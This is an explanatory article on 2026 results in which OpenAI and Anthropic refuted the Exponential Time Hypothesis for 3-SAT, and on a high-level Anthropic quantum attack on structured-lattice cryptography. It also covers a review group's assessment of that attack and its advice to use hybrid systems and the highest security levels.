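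In October 2026 the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a famous assumption about hardness, turned out to be false. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true or false to a set of variables meets many conditions at once. Each condition requires at least one of three statements to hold, such as "A is true, B is false or C is true". With *n* variables there are 2ⁿ possible assignments. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi, who introduced the hypothesis in 1999, proposed that every method needs at least 2ᵃⁿ steps for some fixed *a* greater than zero. Faster methods could lower the exponent, but it would always grow in proportion to *n*.

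OpenAI published a method whose exponent grows more slowly, in proportion to

*n* × log log *n* / √(log *n*)

Anthropic's own refutation, *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), followed almost immediately. Both companies had their proofs checked in Lean, a language for verifying mathematics by computer. People soon found simpler arguments. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) described one a month later.

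The improvement is tiny at practical sizes. With base-2 logarithms and the unknown constant set to 1, the factor that multiplies *n* is 1.05 for 1,000 variables and 0.97 for a million, compared with 1 for trying every assignment. It falls to 0.5 only when the number of variables has 78 digits. The constant could shift these figures, but the result concerns how difficulty grows and doesn't provide a fast program for everyday problems.

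Fortnow also explained in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) why refuting the hypothesis doesn't automatically make other problems easier. Researchers had used the hypothesis to show that many problems are hard. Those results have lost their support, but they could still be true. The new method doesn't help with the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of a set of cities, because translating it into 3-SAT requires too many variables. If a problem of size *n* needs *n*² variables, for example, even a method whose exponent is somewhat below *n*² takes far longer than the 2ⁿ steps of the direct approach.

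Such hypotheses rested on something like the expert consensus behind the 2003 definition of a captcha. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) includes notes, written two years before the refutation, on why researchers believed that two other problems had no substantially faster methods. The main reason was that many people had looked for one and failed. According to the notes, these failures aren't mathematical evidence. They are still some evidence, but how much depends on who has been looking, and in 2026 AI models joined the search.

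### A shortcut through structured lattices

The results Anthropic published in November 2026 came closer to encryption in actual use. They concern lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. To break lattice cryptography, an attacker has to solve problems such as finding the grid point nearest to a given position. Many systems use structured lattices, whose repeating algebraic pattern makes keys shorter and calculations faster. These systems include ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two American standards meant to withstand future quantum computers. Most web browsers and the messaging services Signal and iMessage already use ML-KEM (Ryan 2026, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*).

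Anthropic found a method for quantum computers that exploits this pattern. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the method's running time as roughly *n* to the power of log *n*, where *n* is the size of each structured component and the number of components stays fixed. Doubling *n* makes keys twice as long. Against an ordinary exponential attack, it also doubles the exponent, so 2¹⁰⁰ steps become 2²⁰⁰. Against the new method, the longer keys add much less security, because going from 256 to 512 multiplies the exponent by 81/64, so 2¹⁰⁰ steps would become only about 2¹²⁷.

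These figures show only how the required computation grows with *n*. At the sizes now in use, the new method is vastly slower than older attacks, which are themselves far from practical. The review group estimated that the new method would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break the smallest versions of the two standards. Those standards also reach higher security levels by adding components, not by enlarging *n*, so the small gain in security from a larger *n* doesn't apply directly to the stronger versions. The group nevertheless expected someone to improve the attack soon, but didn't know whether the improvements would make the standards easier to break.

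Lattices without the repeating pattern now look stronger. Anthropic reported no better attack on them and published results that support their security. Designers had accepted the repeating pattern in structured lattices to save time and space, but it also gave the attacker something to exploit. The review group mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. These attacks run on ordinary computers, though they are only slightly faster than exponential.

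Ryan advised organizations that use these standards to do nothing for now, because a hurried change could introduce a mistake more dangerous than the new attack. In the longer term, they should prepare to switch to new key sizes or methods. The review group recommended using the highest security level each application can support and combining systems with different mathematical foundations into hybrids. A well-designed hybrid stays secure unless an attacker can break every part of it. Unlike a series of captchas, a second encryption method adds no delay that the user would notice.

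Attackers can get past encryption without better mathematics if programmers make mistakes when implementing it. Mythos Preview found such mistakes in widely used cryptographic software, and some would let an attacker forge certificates or read encrypted messages. The methods themselves were sound, so a longer key would not have helped. In December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their unreleased models had found more serious weaknesses, in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said these posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the new quantum-resistant standards.

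Once attackers can exploit such a weakness, replacing the system protects only future messages. Fortnow points out that someone can record internet traffic now and decode it years later, when a better computer or method exists.
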